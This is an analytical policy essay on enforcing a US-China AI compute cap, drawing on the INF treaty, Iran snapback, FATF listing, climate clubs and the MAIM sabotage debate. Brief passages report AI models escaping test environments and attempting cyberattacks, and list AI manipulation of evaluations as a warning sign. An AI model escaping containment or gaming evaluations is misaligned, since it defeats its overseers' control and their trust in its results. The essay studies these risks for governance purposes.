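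Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. Russia had then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia replied that the missile could fly only 480 km. It also accused the United States of breaching the treaty, arguing that launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania could fire cruise missiles.

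Washington had disclosed little for years because it wanted to protect its intelligence sources, and it did not publicly identify the missile until late 2017. This secrecy made it harder for allies to support the charge. NATO's foreign ministers jointly declared Russia in violation only in December 2018.

By then Russia had deployed the missile. The Obama administration had pursued the dispute mainly through diplomacy. In December 2017 the Trump administration restricted exports to two Russian companies and began research on an American missile of the banned type. The treaty allowed such research but prohibited production and flight tests. In February 2019 the administration declared a material breach, suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its obligations too. The treaty ended on 2 August, and the United States tested a ground-launched cruise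 missile 16 days later.

If the United States had stayed in the treaty, it would have been observing a ban that Russia was breaking. American officials also wanted to leave so that they could have missiles of this range to counter China, which had never joined. But withdrawal was the kind of restorative response that Iklé had thought weak. Russia kept its missile and no longer had a legal duty to give it up. The United States and its allies paid for new weapons and defences, and European countries within range of the Russian missiles faced much of the added danger.

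### The Iran deal and snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) gave Iran relief from sanctions. In return, Iran agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges.

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal included a "snapback" clause for restoring earlier UN sanctions. A participant could notify the UN Security Council of significant non-performance, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran from the returning sanctions.

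IAEA inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was complying with the deal's main limits. In May 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the deal anyway, objecting that its limits would expire and that it did not cover missiles. He reimposed American sanctions, which also threatened foreign companies that did business with Iran. Many European firms pulled out, although their governments still supported the deal. Iran had no equivalent of snapback against the United States.

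Iran kept to the nuclear deal's limits for a year after the United States withdrew, then exceeded them in steps. In July 2019 it passed the stockpile limit and began enriching uranium to about 4.5 percent. It reached 20 percent in January 2021 and 60 percent that April. Iranian officials called these steps a reversible response to the withdrawal, citing a passage in the deal that let Iran reduce its commitments if sanctions returned. Iran could dilute the uranium, but its engineers would keep what they had learned about advanced centrifuges. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That is more than ten "significant quantities", the agency's term for the approximate amount of material from which a nuclear bomb might be made.

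The United States tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, but 13 of the Council's 15 members opposed it, mostly because Washington had left the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered it on 28 August 2025, after Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites that June and less than two months before the clause would have expired. They offered to delay snapback by up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. Russia and China rejected them as invalid.

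The Iran nuclear deal's snapback mechanism kept a veto from blocking the return of UN sanctions, but it was poorly suited to restoring compliance. All the sanctions returned at once, and lifting them would take a new resolution that any permanent member could veto, so Iran had little reason to expect relief if it returned to the limits. The sanctions hurt Iranians most, and European companies also lost business. The United States had left the deal first and faced no penalty under it. An AI agreement would have the same gap if it punished cheating but let a party leave without cause.

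### Are most breaches deliberate?

Deliberate decisions like these may be unusual. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that governments generally sign treaties they mean to keep. They attribute most breaches to ambiguous wording, governments' inability to control everyone within their territory, and required economic and social changes that take longer than planned. Because punishment does little about these causes and is hard to organise, they recommend encouraging compliance through reporting, consultation, technical help and agreed interpretations. The agreed statements that settled the early ABM disputes are a good example.

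In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little of them. They define an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. States can usually gain more by cheating on deeper agreements, so these need stronger enforcement. Good compliance with shallow treaties therefore cannot show that deep ones would last without punishment.

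A strict compute cap would demand a lot of states, because it would stop training runs that companies and armies badly want. It would also produce plenty of honest breaches. A company might treat two linked runs as separate, or an understaffed regulator might miss a cluster. Consultation is the right way to handle such cases, provided it has a deadline. Without one, the parties could keep discussing violations and never resolve them. Roberts quotes an American defence secretary's complaint that the US-Soviet commission on compliance was "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept".

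### Responses to a forbidden training run

Suppose China trained a model with ten times the agreed amount of compute. The United States could respond by training one of the same size. This threat would be credible, since the Pentagon and many companies would probably want to do it. But if the two governments had agreed on the cap because such models were dangerous, this response would create a second dangerous model. The race would also be hard to stop there, because neither side could prove that it had deleted every copy of its model, whereas the Soviet Union could show that it had taken down a radar.

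| Response | Time to take effect | Cost to the violator | Cost to the responder | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the run | Months | Its lead | A second dangerous model and a new race | Not verifiably |
| Withholding chips | Months or years | Future compute | Lost sales and counter-retaliation | Yes |
| Suspending benefits of the agreement | Days or weeks | Whatever the agreement provided | Usually its own share of them | Yes |
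| Agreed brake | Hours or days, with equipment in place | Delay to its projects | Delay to its own, if the brake covers both | Yes, apart from lost time |

Withholding chips punishes a violator only if the violator wants them. In autumn 2025 China's internet regulator again told companies not to buy from Nvidia, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. That December The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025), an opinion article, argued that China did not want the chips Washington had just approved for sale. That claim is probably overstated, because Chinese companies kept buying smuggled chips. A more serious problem is that withholding chips does not affect a training run already under way on chips the violator owns.

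Salib wants to use the threat of throttling trade to obtain a deal, and the same threat could help enforce one. The restrictions would cover far more than chips, but China can retaliate with its own. In *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence*, Triolo describes how Beijing responded to American chip controls with restrictions on critical minerals.

Suspending benefits would be quicker and easier to control, but the agreement would first have to provide some. It might guarantee each side a yearly supply of certain chips or access to the other's safety tests. Each party would then always have something to lose by breaking the limit. This is an argument against permanently banning all chip sales before negotiations begin.

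Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposed in September 2026 that Washington and Beijing should agree on when to slow or pause AI development instead of how fast AI may advance. The warning signs would include rapid growth in the research AI systems do on their own, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual jumps in chip use. If these signs showed that a dangerous capability was developing faster than safeguards, specified development steps would slow or pause before anyone reached that capability.

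A brake of this kind responds to a danger, which can arise without cheating. It could encourage concealment, because a developer that reported its warning signs honestly would have to stop while one that hid them carried on. Most of the signs appear first in developers' own records. To make honesty the better choice, the agreement could pause comparable work in both countries after an honest report, and withdraw its benefits from a state that concealed a sign. But a state that was behind might then welcome alarms and raise doubtful ones.

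Whichever response the parties choose, drafting its text in advance would save time. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends ready-made treaty frameworks with agreed red lines that governments could adopt quickly in a crisis. The paper covers reaching new agreements, but negotiators could also attach a schedule of pre-drafted responses to an existing one.

### Credible threats and false alarms

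A threat is believable if the government making it would still want to carry it out after a breach. Suppose that government puts the chance that its rival has cheated at q. Ignoring a real breach would cost it L, and responding would avoid that loss. Responding costs K in lost trade and counter-retaliation, plus F if the accusation turns out to be false. It should respond if qL > K + (1−q)F, or

q > (K + F) / (L + F)

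If L is 10 and F is 4, the government should act once it is 43 percent sure of cheating when K is 2, 64 percent sure when K is 5, and 86 percent sure when K is 8. In the earlier example of inspection alarms, one alarm meant a 30 percent chance of cheating and two independent alarms meant 77 percent. Two alarms would justify a response when K is 2 or 5, but not when K is 8.

China can raise K far more than a weak country can. It controls roughly 70 percent of the world's supply of rare earths, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*. The United States can likewise make any Chinese response expensive. Between such rivals, modest penalties can deter more than drastic ones because governments are more likely to impose them. For example, a penalty of 20 with a 10 percent chance of being imposed has an expected cost to the violator of 2, while a penalty of 5 with an 80 percent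 chance has an expected cost of 4.

Governments can also make a threat believable by making the penalty automatic. If both sides agree that an alarm will automatically suspend chip deliveries, no leader has to order the suspension and no ally has to vote for it. But false alarms would also trigger the penalty. If one alarm is enough, the detector in the earlier example would trigger it against a compliant state about once every ten years. Requiring two independent alarms would make such mistakes much rarer but let more cheats escape.

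A sensible compromise is to automate only the steps that are easy to undo. One alarm could pause the suspect cluster and give inspectors access within days. A second could suspend chip deliveries. National leaders would have to decide whether to match the run or leave the agreement. Each step should also have stated conditions for ending it. The pause could end when inspectors had accounted for the cluster's chip-hours, and deliveries could resume once the violator had shut down the forbidden project and accepted closer monitoring for a year. If the model already existed, the violator might have to run it only at jointly monitored sites, though hidden copies would remain a risk.

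Nuclear planners faced a similar choice between speed and certainty. According to a passage quoted on the blog Isegoria, a force able to react within fifteen minutes may deter well, but it confronts leaders with "an awful choice" when they are unsure of the warning. Missiles that can survive an attack reduce the need for haste. For AI, each side could keep a reserve of idle chips under joint seal, to use only if the other side's breach was confirmed. A government that knew it could catch up within months would have less need to act on a doubtful alarm. It could also use the reserve to break the cap itself, so its rival would want cameras on the building and a say in when the seals came off.

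## Pressing states that stay out or do not enforce

If a company trains a model far above an AI cap in a country that never accepted the cap, other countries face the same danger as if a party to the deal had cheated, even though the host country has broken no promise. This problem would arise soon after a deal. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

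### What a state owes without a treaty

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, but every state must take reasonable care that people in its territory do not seriously harm other states, a general duty called due diligence. During the American Civil War, a private shipyard near Liverpool built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy. Britain was neutral, but its officials failed to stop the ship from leaving, and it captured or sank dozens of Union merchant ships. In 1872 arbitrators in Geneva ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold for the damage the *Alabama* and other such ships had caused.

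Due diligence requires only effort, so a government that passes sensible laws and enforces them carefully has done its duty even if a company evades them. The duty is also a weak basis for an AI limit, because a large training run does not harm another state by itself. If a model trained in one country later attacked hospitals in another, the victim state would have a much better legal case, but the model would already exist.

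The UN Security Council closed a similar gap for weapons of mass destruction in April 2004. Investigators had just exposed the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which had ordered centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia. Malaysia then had no comprehensive law on such exports. Resolution 1540 binds every UN member, including states that have signed none of the weapons treaties. They must adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that stop non-state actors from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must control the related materials, for example through physical protection and export licences.

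More than 180 of the 193 UN members have filed at least one report on their laws. But the Council left each government to judge which laws are appropriate, and the committee that reads the reports cannot punish anyone. It mostly records which laws exist, not whether governments enforce them. Bans on the weapons are more common than measures to account for and secure the materials. Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act only in 2010, six years after the resolution, and in July 2025 used it to require permits for exports of American AI chips.

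A similar resolution on AI could bind every country at once. If the United States and China agreed to it, that would remove two of the five possible vetoes, though Russia, Britain or France could still block the resolution. Waiting six years for countries to pass national laws would be far too long.

### Unable or unwilling

Some governments would fail to enforce a cap because they lacked inspectors or a suitable law, and others because they liked the revenue. Some international law already distinguishes between these cases. *Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2011) explains that the International Criminal Court may take over a prosecution only if the state concerned is "unwilling or unable" to carry it out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a mild rule for a party that misses a deadline despite taking "all practicable steps". According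 to UNEP's *Article 4A*, that party must stop exporting used and recycled stocks of the chemical, except for destruction.

Penalties do little to help a government that cannot comply, but an unwilling government may pretend to be unable. Offering help is one way to tell the difference. A government that lacks inspectors has less reason to turn away foreign ones than an unwilling government does, although it might still refuse them to protect military secrets.

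### Four ways to exclude a state

Hathaway and Shapiro call enforcement that denies a rule-breaker the benefits of cooperation "outcasting". It needs no police force, because the other states stop trading or sharing with the outcast. Opinio Juris' *Outcasting* (2011) applies the idea to countries that refuse to join agreements for fear of losing sovereignty and calls them "voluntary outcasts". The table compares three working examples and one proposal.

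| Model | Who decides | What the state loses | How it gets back in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | The treaty itself; a meeting of the parties grants exemptions | Trade in the listed chemicals and some products containing them | Joins, or proves that it complies |
| Financial Action Task Force | Member governments, by consensus | Easy access to foreign banks and investors | Completes an action plan and passes a visit |
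| US nuclear sanctions laws | The president, under rules set by Congress | Aid, arms and credit | Gets a waiver or a change in the law |
| Climate club (proposed) | Members agree a carbon price; tariffs follow automatically | A percentage of the value of its exports to members | Adopts the carbon price |

The Montreal Protocol required parties to ban imports of the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. UNEP's *Article 4* allows trade with a state that has not joined if a meeting of the parties finds that the state fully complies and it has submitted the data to prove it. Taiwan could enter an AI regime this way. Scher and colleagues point out that it already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

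Every UN member has now joined the Protocol, but the trade bans were only part of the reason. Chemical companies had found substitutes, and China and India joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund for developing countries' costs. The bans were meant both to attract members and to stop production from moving to non-members. In a chapter on the trade measures, Duncan Brack reports that the negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more.

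The parties also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a solvent, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. AI presents the same difficulty, because a customs officer can recognise a server full of restricted chips but cannot tell whether a piece of software was written by a model trained above the cap.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. It publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls that have committed to fix specific problems by agreed dates, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). The list had 22 entries in June 2026, and a separate blacklist named North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, according to Sanction Scanner's *FATF Plenary June 2026* (2026). FATF cannot fine anyone, but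 banks check transactions with listed countries more closely or avoid them. The economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 IMF working paper that grey-listing cuts capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP.

Countries regularly get off the list. FATF (2025) removed Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa after they completed their action plans, and FATF (2026) removed Algeria and Namibia after successful on-site visits. South Africa had spent 32 months on the list. That is fast enough for reforming a banking system, but too slow for responding to a training run that takes months.

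A government that can waive a penalty may do so when it needs the offender's help, as the United States did with Pakistan. In 1979 President Carter cut off aid under a 1976 law because Pakistan was building an enrichment plant. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan as a supply route to the Afghan rebels, and in 1981 Congress allowed a waiver and approved a large aid programme. President George H. W. Bush stopped the aid again in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan.

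A 1994 US law made penalties for a nuclear test almost automatic. India tested in May 1998, and Pakistan did so later that month, even though the United States had just penalized India. That July Congress exempted credit for food sales, in time for American farmers to bid for a Pakistani wheat order. In October it let the president waive most of the other penalties for a year. President George W. Bush lifted the remaining test sanctions on both countries on 22 September 2001, when he wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, though neither country had given up its nuclear weapons.

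### The climate club

The climate club exists only as a proposal, but *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) calculates how large a penalty it would need to deter free-riding. In the simplest version of the model, a country with 10 percent of world output suffers 10 percent of the damage from its emissions, so acting alone it would set a carbon price at only a tenth of the level that would be best for the world. Nordhaus proposes that club members adopt a common minimum price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

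He simulated the choices of 15 countries and regions at four carbon prices, with tariffs from zero to 10 percent. With no tariff, none of them joined. A tariff of 3 percent achieved all the possible gains at a carbon price of $25 a ton, and 5 percent achieved nearly all of them at $50. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not get everyone to join, because many countries found it cheaper to pay the tariff. Across the cases with a tariff, the United States joined 70 percent of the time, China 63 percent, India 53 percent and South Africa, with its carbon-intensive economy, 45 percent.

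These results suggest that a modest penalty can support a modest limit, but a demanding limit needs a much larger penalty. Using a similar design, Bourany (2024) also finds that a club must lower its carbon tax to attract more countries. An AI cap as strict as the draft treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP limit would be closer to the $100 case.

Nordhaus's model is too optimistic for AI for two reasons. He assumes that a treaty would prohibit non-members from retaliating against the tariff, and he leaves out catastrophic thresholds. Emissions add up, so a climate club that covers most of them achieves most of the benefit, but a single country outside an AI club could host a dangerous AI model.

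### Threats work best on dependent states

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that nuclear sanctions are more effective than they appear. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) finds that since the late 1970s they have failed to halt existing weapons programmes but have deterred other states from starting them. Leaders who expect sanctions to hurt don't start a programme, so governments mainly impose sanctions on states that can bear them.

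Suppose that 20 states consider building a bomb, and the threat of sanctions deters the 15 that depend on American trade and protection. The other five go ahead, and sanctions stop one of them. If we count only the sanctions that were imposed, the success rate is 20 percent, even though the policy stopped 16 of the 20 states.

Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 but only a couple have since, according to Nicholas Miller of Brown University. In tests on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and a data set of American sanctions, he found that countries more dependent on the United States were less likely to start one. South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on American protection, gave up programmes they had already started.

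The timing alone is weak evidence, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and nuclear suppliers tightened their export rules later that decade. The link with dependence is stronger evidence, but dependent countries often also had an American security guarantee, which reduced their need for a bomb. In a review published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, Julia MacDonald found Miller's case for sanctions convincing.

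For AI, this suggests announcing the penalty before a country builds a large data centre. Many potential hosts depend on American chips, and some also depend on Chinese trade and loans. A joint threat from the United States and China would leave hosts that depend on both with few alternatives.

### China can answer in kind

China is not a dependent state in this sense. Hathaway and Shapiro observe that the more a country contributes to a group, the more the others lose by excluding it. In a dispute over online gambling, the World Trade Organization authorised Antigua to suspend obligations to the United States worth $21 million a year. Antigua had not used this right by 2011, and Hathaway and Shapiro think this was partly because it bought more than half its imports from the United States.

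According to Third Way's *Will Trump Give Away the Farm in Beijing*, China used its hold over rare earths in the 2025 tariff dispute, which escalated until both sides made concessions. By May 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the two governments were negotiating a balanced package of about $30 billion in "non-sensitive" goods, and the United States had made easing restrictions on critical minerals a priority. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, Michael McFaul (2026) estimates that a sharp break with China would cost the American economy more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade.

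Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib nevertheless want to use economic pressure on China to get a deal. They published their proposal in October 2026, after unreleased AI models escaped from test environments at American companies and attempted cyberattacks. China would refuse to be locked into second place, but the threat of throttling is meant to make it prefer a limit on both countries to racing under restrictions.

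The repeated game described earlier shows why this could work. In that game, deterring a lagging state from cheating required a detection rate of 0.78. If throttling cut what an open race is worth to that state from 1 to 0, the required rate would fall to 0.26. Chinese retaliation would also make the race worse for the United States, giving Washington more reason to keep the deal.

The threat helps only if Beijing believes that Washington would carry it out if there is no deal and drop it if there is one. Beijing has reason to doubt both, since Washington has sold exemptions from its own chip controls. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group expects Washington to keep to a middle path between deal-making and strict enforcement. Restricting chips alone would give Chinese buyers another reason to choose Huawei. China would find it harder to replace what it lost under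 wider trade restrictions, but these would cost the United States much more.

Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that the United States and China should keep safety talks separate from their economic competition. She notes that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has warned that such talks could become another attempt to contain China. A threat of throttling would strengthen that suspicion. But the 2025 trade dispute ended in a bargain, so Chinese leaders will sometimes negotiate under pressure when they can apply pressure of their own.

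### Enforcement steps in the draft treaty

If the United States and China did agree, they could press other states together. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-parties and would need permission to sell them other advanced chips. Countries that joined could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

When one party suspects another, the accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council calls for an inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours. The council can then require more monitoring, call for sanctions or order the state to give up hardware. These deadlines bind only countries that have joined.

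The later steps apply to anyone and include trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. In emergencies, the draft lets states skip them and go straight to sabotage or force. It also assumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence. This assumption would save time, but it would treat a hospital group that trained a large diagnostic model without permission as a threat to humanity until the facts were clear.

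A state cannot escape the limits by withdrawing, because it must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves. A country might therefore find it safer never to join.

### An unlicensed data centre, from notice to delisting

A mid-sized country might stay out of an agreement that caps training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP, while a private company there operates 200,000 H100-equivalents and rents them to a foreign developer. At 40 percent of full speed, the chips could complete a forbidden run in about 145 days. If the members find the site on day 30 through satellite images and chip records, they have about 115 days left. They might proceed as follows.

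| Days after notice | What the members do | What the host can do to stop the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Send their evidence and offer inspectors, a draft law and money | Reply within five days and pause the cluster |
| 6 | Stop chips, spare parts and software support for the site's owner | Let inspectors in |
| 14 | List the country and suspend all AI chip deliveries to it | Order the power company to cut off the site |
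| 30 | Freeze the owner's assets and ban visas for those responsible | The same |
| 60 | Restrict wider trade and appeal to the Security Council | The same |

If the host replies that it has no legal power to close the site, the members can help it draft an emergency order, and they should not list the host while the cluster is paused. If the host refuses, the penalties increase. None of the penalties stops chips that are already running, so they work only if the host government gives in before day 115. If the foreign developer comes from a member country, its own government may be able to stop it sooner.

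Suppose the host cuts the power on day 40. Inspectors account for the chip-hours and move the half-trained model to a monitored site. Chip deliveries to the rest of the country should resume at once, because the immediate danger is over. The owner's assets can stay frozen until the site closes or gets a licence. The country comes off the list once it has passed a law and a visit confirms that someone enforces it.

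### Unequal rules, evasion and sanctions that never end

The host could fairly complain that the rules are unequal. The draft treaty would let the United States and China, unlike smaller countries, use their seats on the Executive Council to veto a challenge inspection at home. FATF has a similar weakness. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has never put Russia on either list, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

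Hathaway and Shapiro reply that powerful states have an advantage with or without such arrangements, and that membership can at least give weak states a share of the benefits. They also warn that states that always lose may start to undermine the rules. An AI agreement could reduce this risk by publishing a single set of tests that applies to every country and giving some mid-sized states a vote on listing. The United States and China would also have to accept inspections at home, or the host would have little reason to think the cap was about safety.

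Evasion through third countries is a more practical problem. China Focus describes how supply chains rerouted around American tariffs on Chinese goods. If the data centre earns the host $500 million a year and the penalties would cost it $1.2 billion without evasion, the host gains by holding out only when it can recover more than 58 percent of that loss through other countries. A further $200 million a year in benefits, available only to states that comply, would raise the break-even point to 75 percent.

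Agreements can also make evasion harder. The convention on trade in endangered species requires its members to demand the same kind of paperwork from non-members as from each other, so a shipment needs valid documents if either country involved is a party. A chip registry could apply the same rule by refusing support to any chip with a gap in its history. Developers could still rent chips abroad, so data centres would also have to identify their customers.

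Sanctions often outlive their purpose. In 1974 Congress restricted trade with the Soviet Union to press it to let Jews emigrate. They could emigrate freely from around the time the Soviet Union collapsed, but the law continued to apply to Russia until 2012. A state that expects sanctions to continue after it complies has little reason to comply. Miller (2019) recommends prompt and meaningful sanctions relief, backed by export credits and clear legal guidance, and advises governments to put nonproliferation ahead of other disputes. A review of his work published by ISSF adds that presidents are tempted to abandon promises made by presidents of the other party, as Trump did with the Iran deal.

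The agreement could specify when penalties end. Under the endangered species convention, recommendations to suspend trade end as soon as a country returns to compliance. For AI, penalties could lapse 30 days after inspectors certified that the host complied, unless members voted to keep them. This would make relief the default, the reverse of snapback. A host might comply just long enough to get its chips back, so inspections would have to continue after the penalties ended.

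## Sabotage and force

Sabotage or a missile strike might stop a training run on chips a developer already owns, which sanctions can't do. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments will threaten both sabotage and missile strikes. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

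Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reason that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop weapons that overwhelmed every rival, perhaps even nuclear-armed ones. If the state lost control of the system, its rivals would still be in danger. Rivals would therefore try to disable the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would hesitate to start one. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They expect it to arise by default and want governments to make it more stable.

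MAIM mainly threatens to make a rival's project fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens terrible punishment after an attack. Under MAIM, the attacker would start with small steps to give the rival chances to back down.

| Step | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a laboratory's messages | Does not slow the project |
| Covert sabotage | An insider corrupts a training run | Developers can restart from a saved copy |
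| Open cyberattack | Hackers disable a data centre or its power supply | May bring retaliation |
| Physical attack | Missiles hit data centres | Many targets, and an act of war |
| Broader hostilities | Strikes on targets unrelated to AI | Could lead to nuclear war |

The threat of attack can deter a rival only if the government making it can see how far the rival's project has progressed and has the means to disable it. The rival must also know what would provoke an attack and be able to expect that none will come if it holds back.

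### Seeing progress and drawing a line

Spies and satellites can follow chips and data centres, but they may miss a better training method. Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model, released in January 2025, with much less infrastructure than its American competitors used, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations admitted they were surprised. Conversely, a government that stockpiled chips for a national cloud service might appear to be bidding for dominance. The spying needed to tell the difference could raise tensions, since a spy who learns how far a project has got may also steal its methods.

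Hendrycks and colleagues favour drawing the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI draft treaty, argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that this line is too late and too vague. A model that gets better at programming also gets better at AI research, whether or not its developer intended that. A company could hand a little more of its research to AI each month without giving a rival an obvious reason to attack.

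Abecassis also finds Hendrycks and colleagues' argument circular. They expect the threat of attack to persuade states to accept inspections, but a government can't credibly threaten to punish violations that it needs inspections to detect.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that by most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that vague lines can deter. Nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test the limit. Governments could clarify their lines through regular talks, and a small act of sabotage could serve as a warning.

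The comparison with infrastructure is only partly convincing. Everyone would notice if the power grid went down, but research passes from people to machines gradually and inside private buildings. Abecassis proposes setting the threshold earlier, at advanced chip production or large concentrations of compute. The threat would then enforce a compute cap, which outsiders can check more easily than the autonomy of a research system. It would also put at risk many projects that nobody considers dangerous yet.

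### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they can usually return to the last good one after an attack. Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed the projects down. These exercises were a small sample of games and don't show what real agencies could do.

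*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney) adds that a government could rebuild a destroyed data centre, move training elsewhere or put its machines underground. Cutting the electricity may not stop a data centre quickly either. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study of how American authorities might lawfully shut down a dangerous system, describes two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Backup power could do the same after a foreign attack on power lines, although the generators would eventually need more fuel.

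The number of targets is a harder problem. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide, of which about 14.5 million would be in the United States if its share of the whole stock matches its share of recent additions. An attack that destroyed 99 percent of the US chips would leave the equivalent of 145,000 H100s. At 40 percent of full speed, those could still perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about 200 days if engineers could link the surviving sites.

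The United States would still lose its lead after such an attack, and that might be all the attacker wanted. Hendrycks and Khoja stress how exposed the industry is. Frontier data centres are too large and too hot to hide underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting all this would take money and time that a country in a race would rather spend on research.

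Their reply also makes the more modest claim that MAIM would be useful even if it did not prevent superintelligence, because it could slow dangerous projects for some years while states built a more verifiable arrangement. This is easier to defend than the original claim that no power would dare to bid for dominance. But the delay is much less useful if governments spend it preparing for the next attack.

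Better defences would make the threat more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want governments to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. This would be difficult for companies, which also have to keep out criminals and spies.

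### What the threatened state would do

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a government loses its AI programme whether it gives in or suffers the attack, so it may as well carry on and hope that the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that carrying on would bring further escalation, and that the government would have to spend heavily on protection even if nobody attacked.

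The state under threat can also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so even a cyberattack on an American project could carry some risk of nuclear war. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds a significant gap in American strategy here, and recommends that Washington commit in advance to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals or sabotages American AI systems. Credible commitments of this kind would make MAIM less credible.

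A Chinese threat to attack American projects gives Washington little reason to stop unless China stops too and Washington believes that the attacks would end. The leading state would also have to convince its rival that it would not use a decisive advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines ways for the United States to do so, including writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI models follow. Delaney doubts in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that any promise made beforehand could bind a state that no longer had to fear anyone.

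In that December 2025 review, Delaney roughly estimated a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, Delaney gave a 60 percent chance that China would attack American projects effectively enough to delay them by six months, and then a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen. Raising each estimate by ten points gives 39 percent, and lowering each by ten points gives 15 percent. Delaney treats the three as largely independent, but notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects Washington to fight back.

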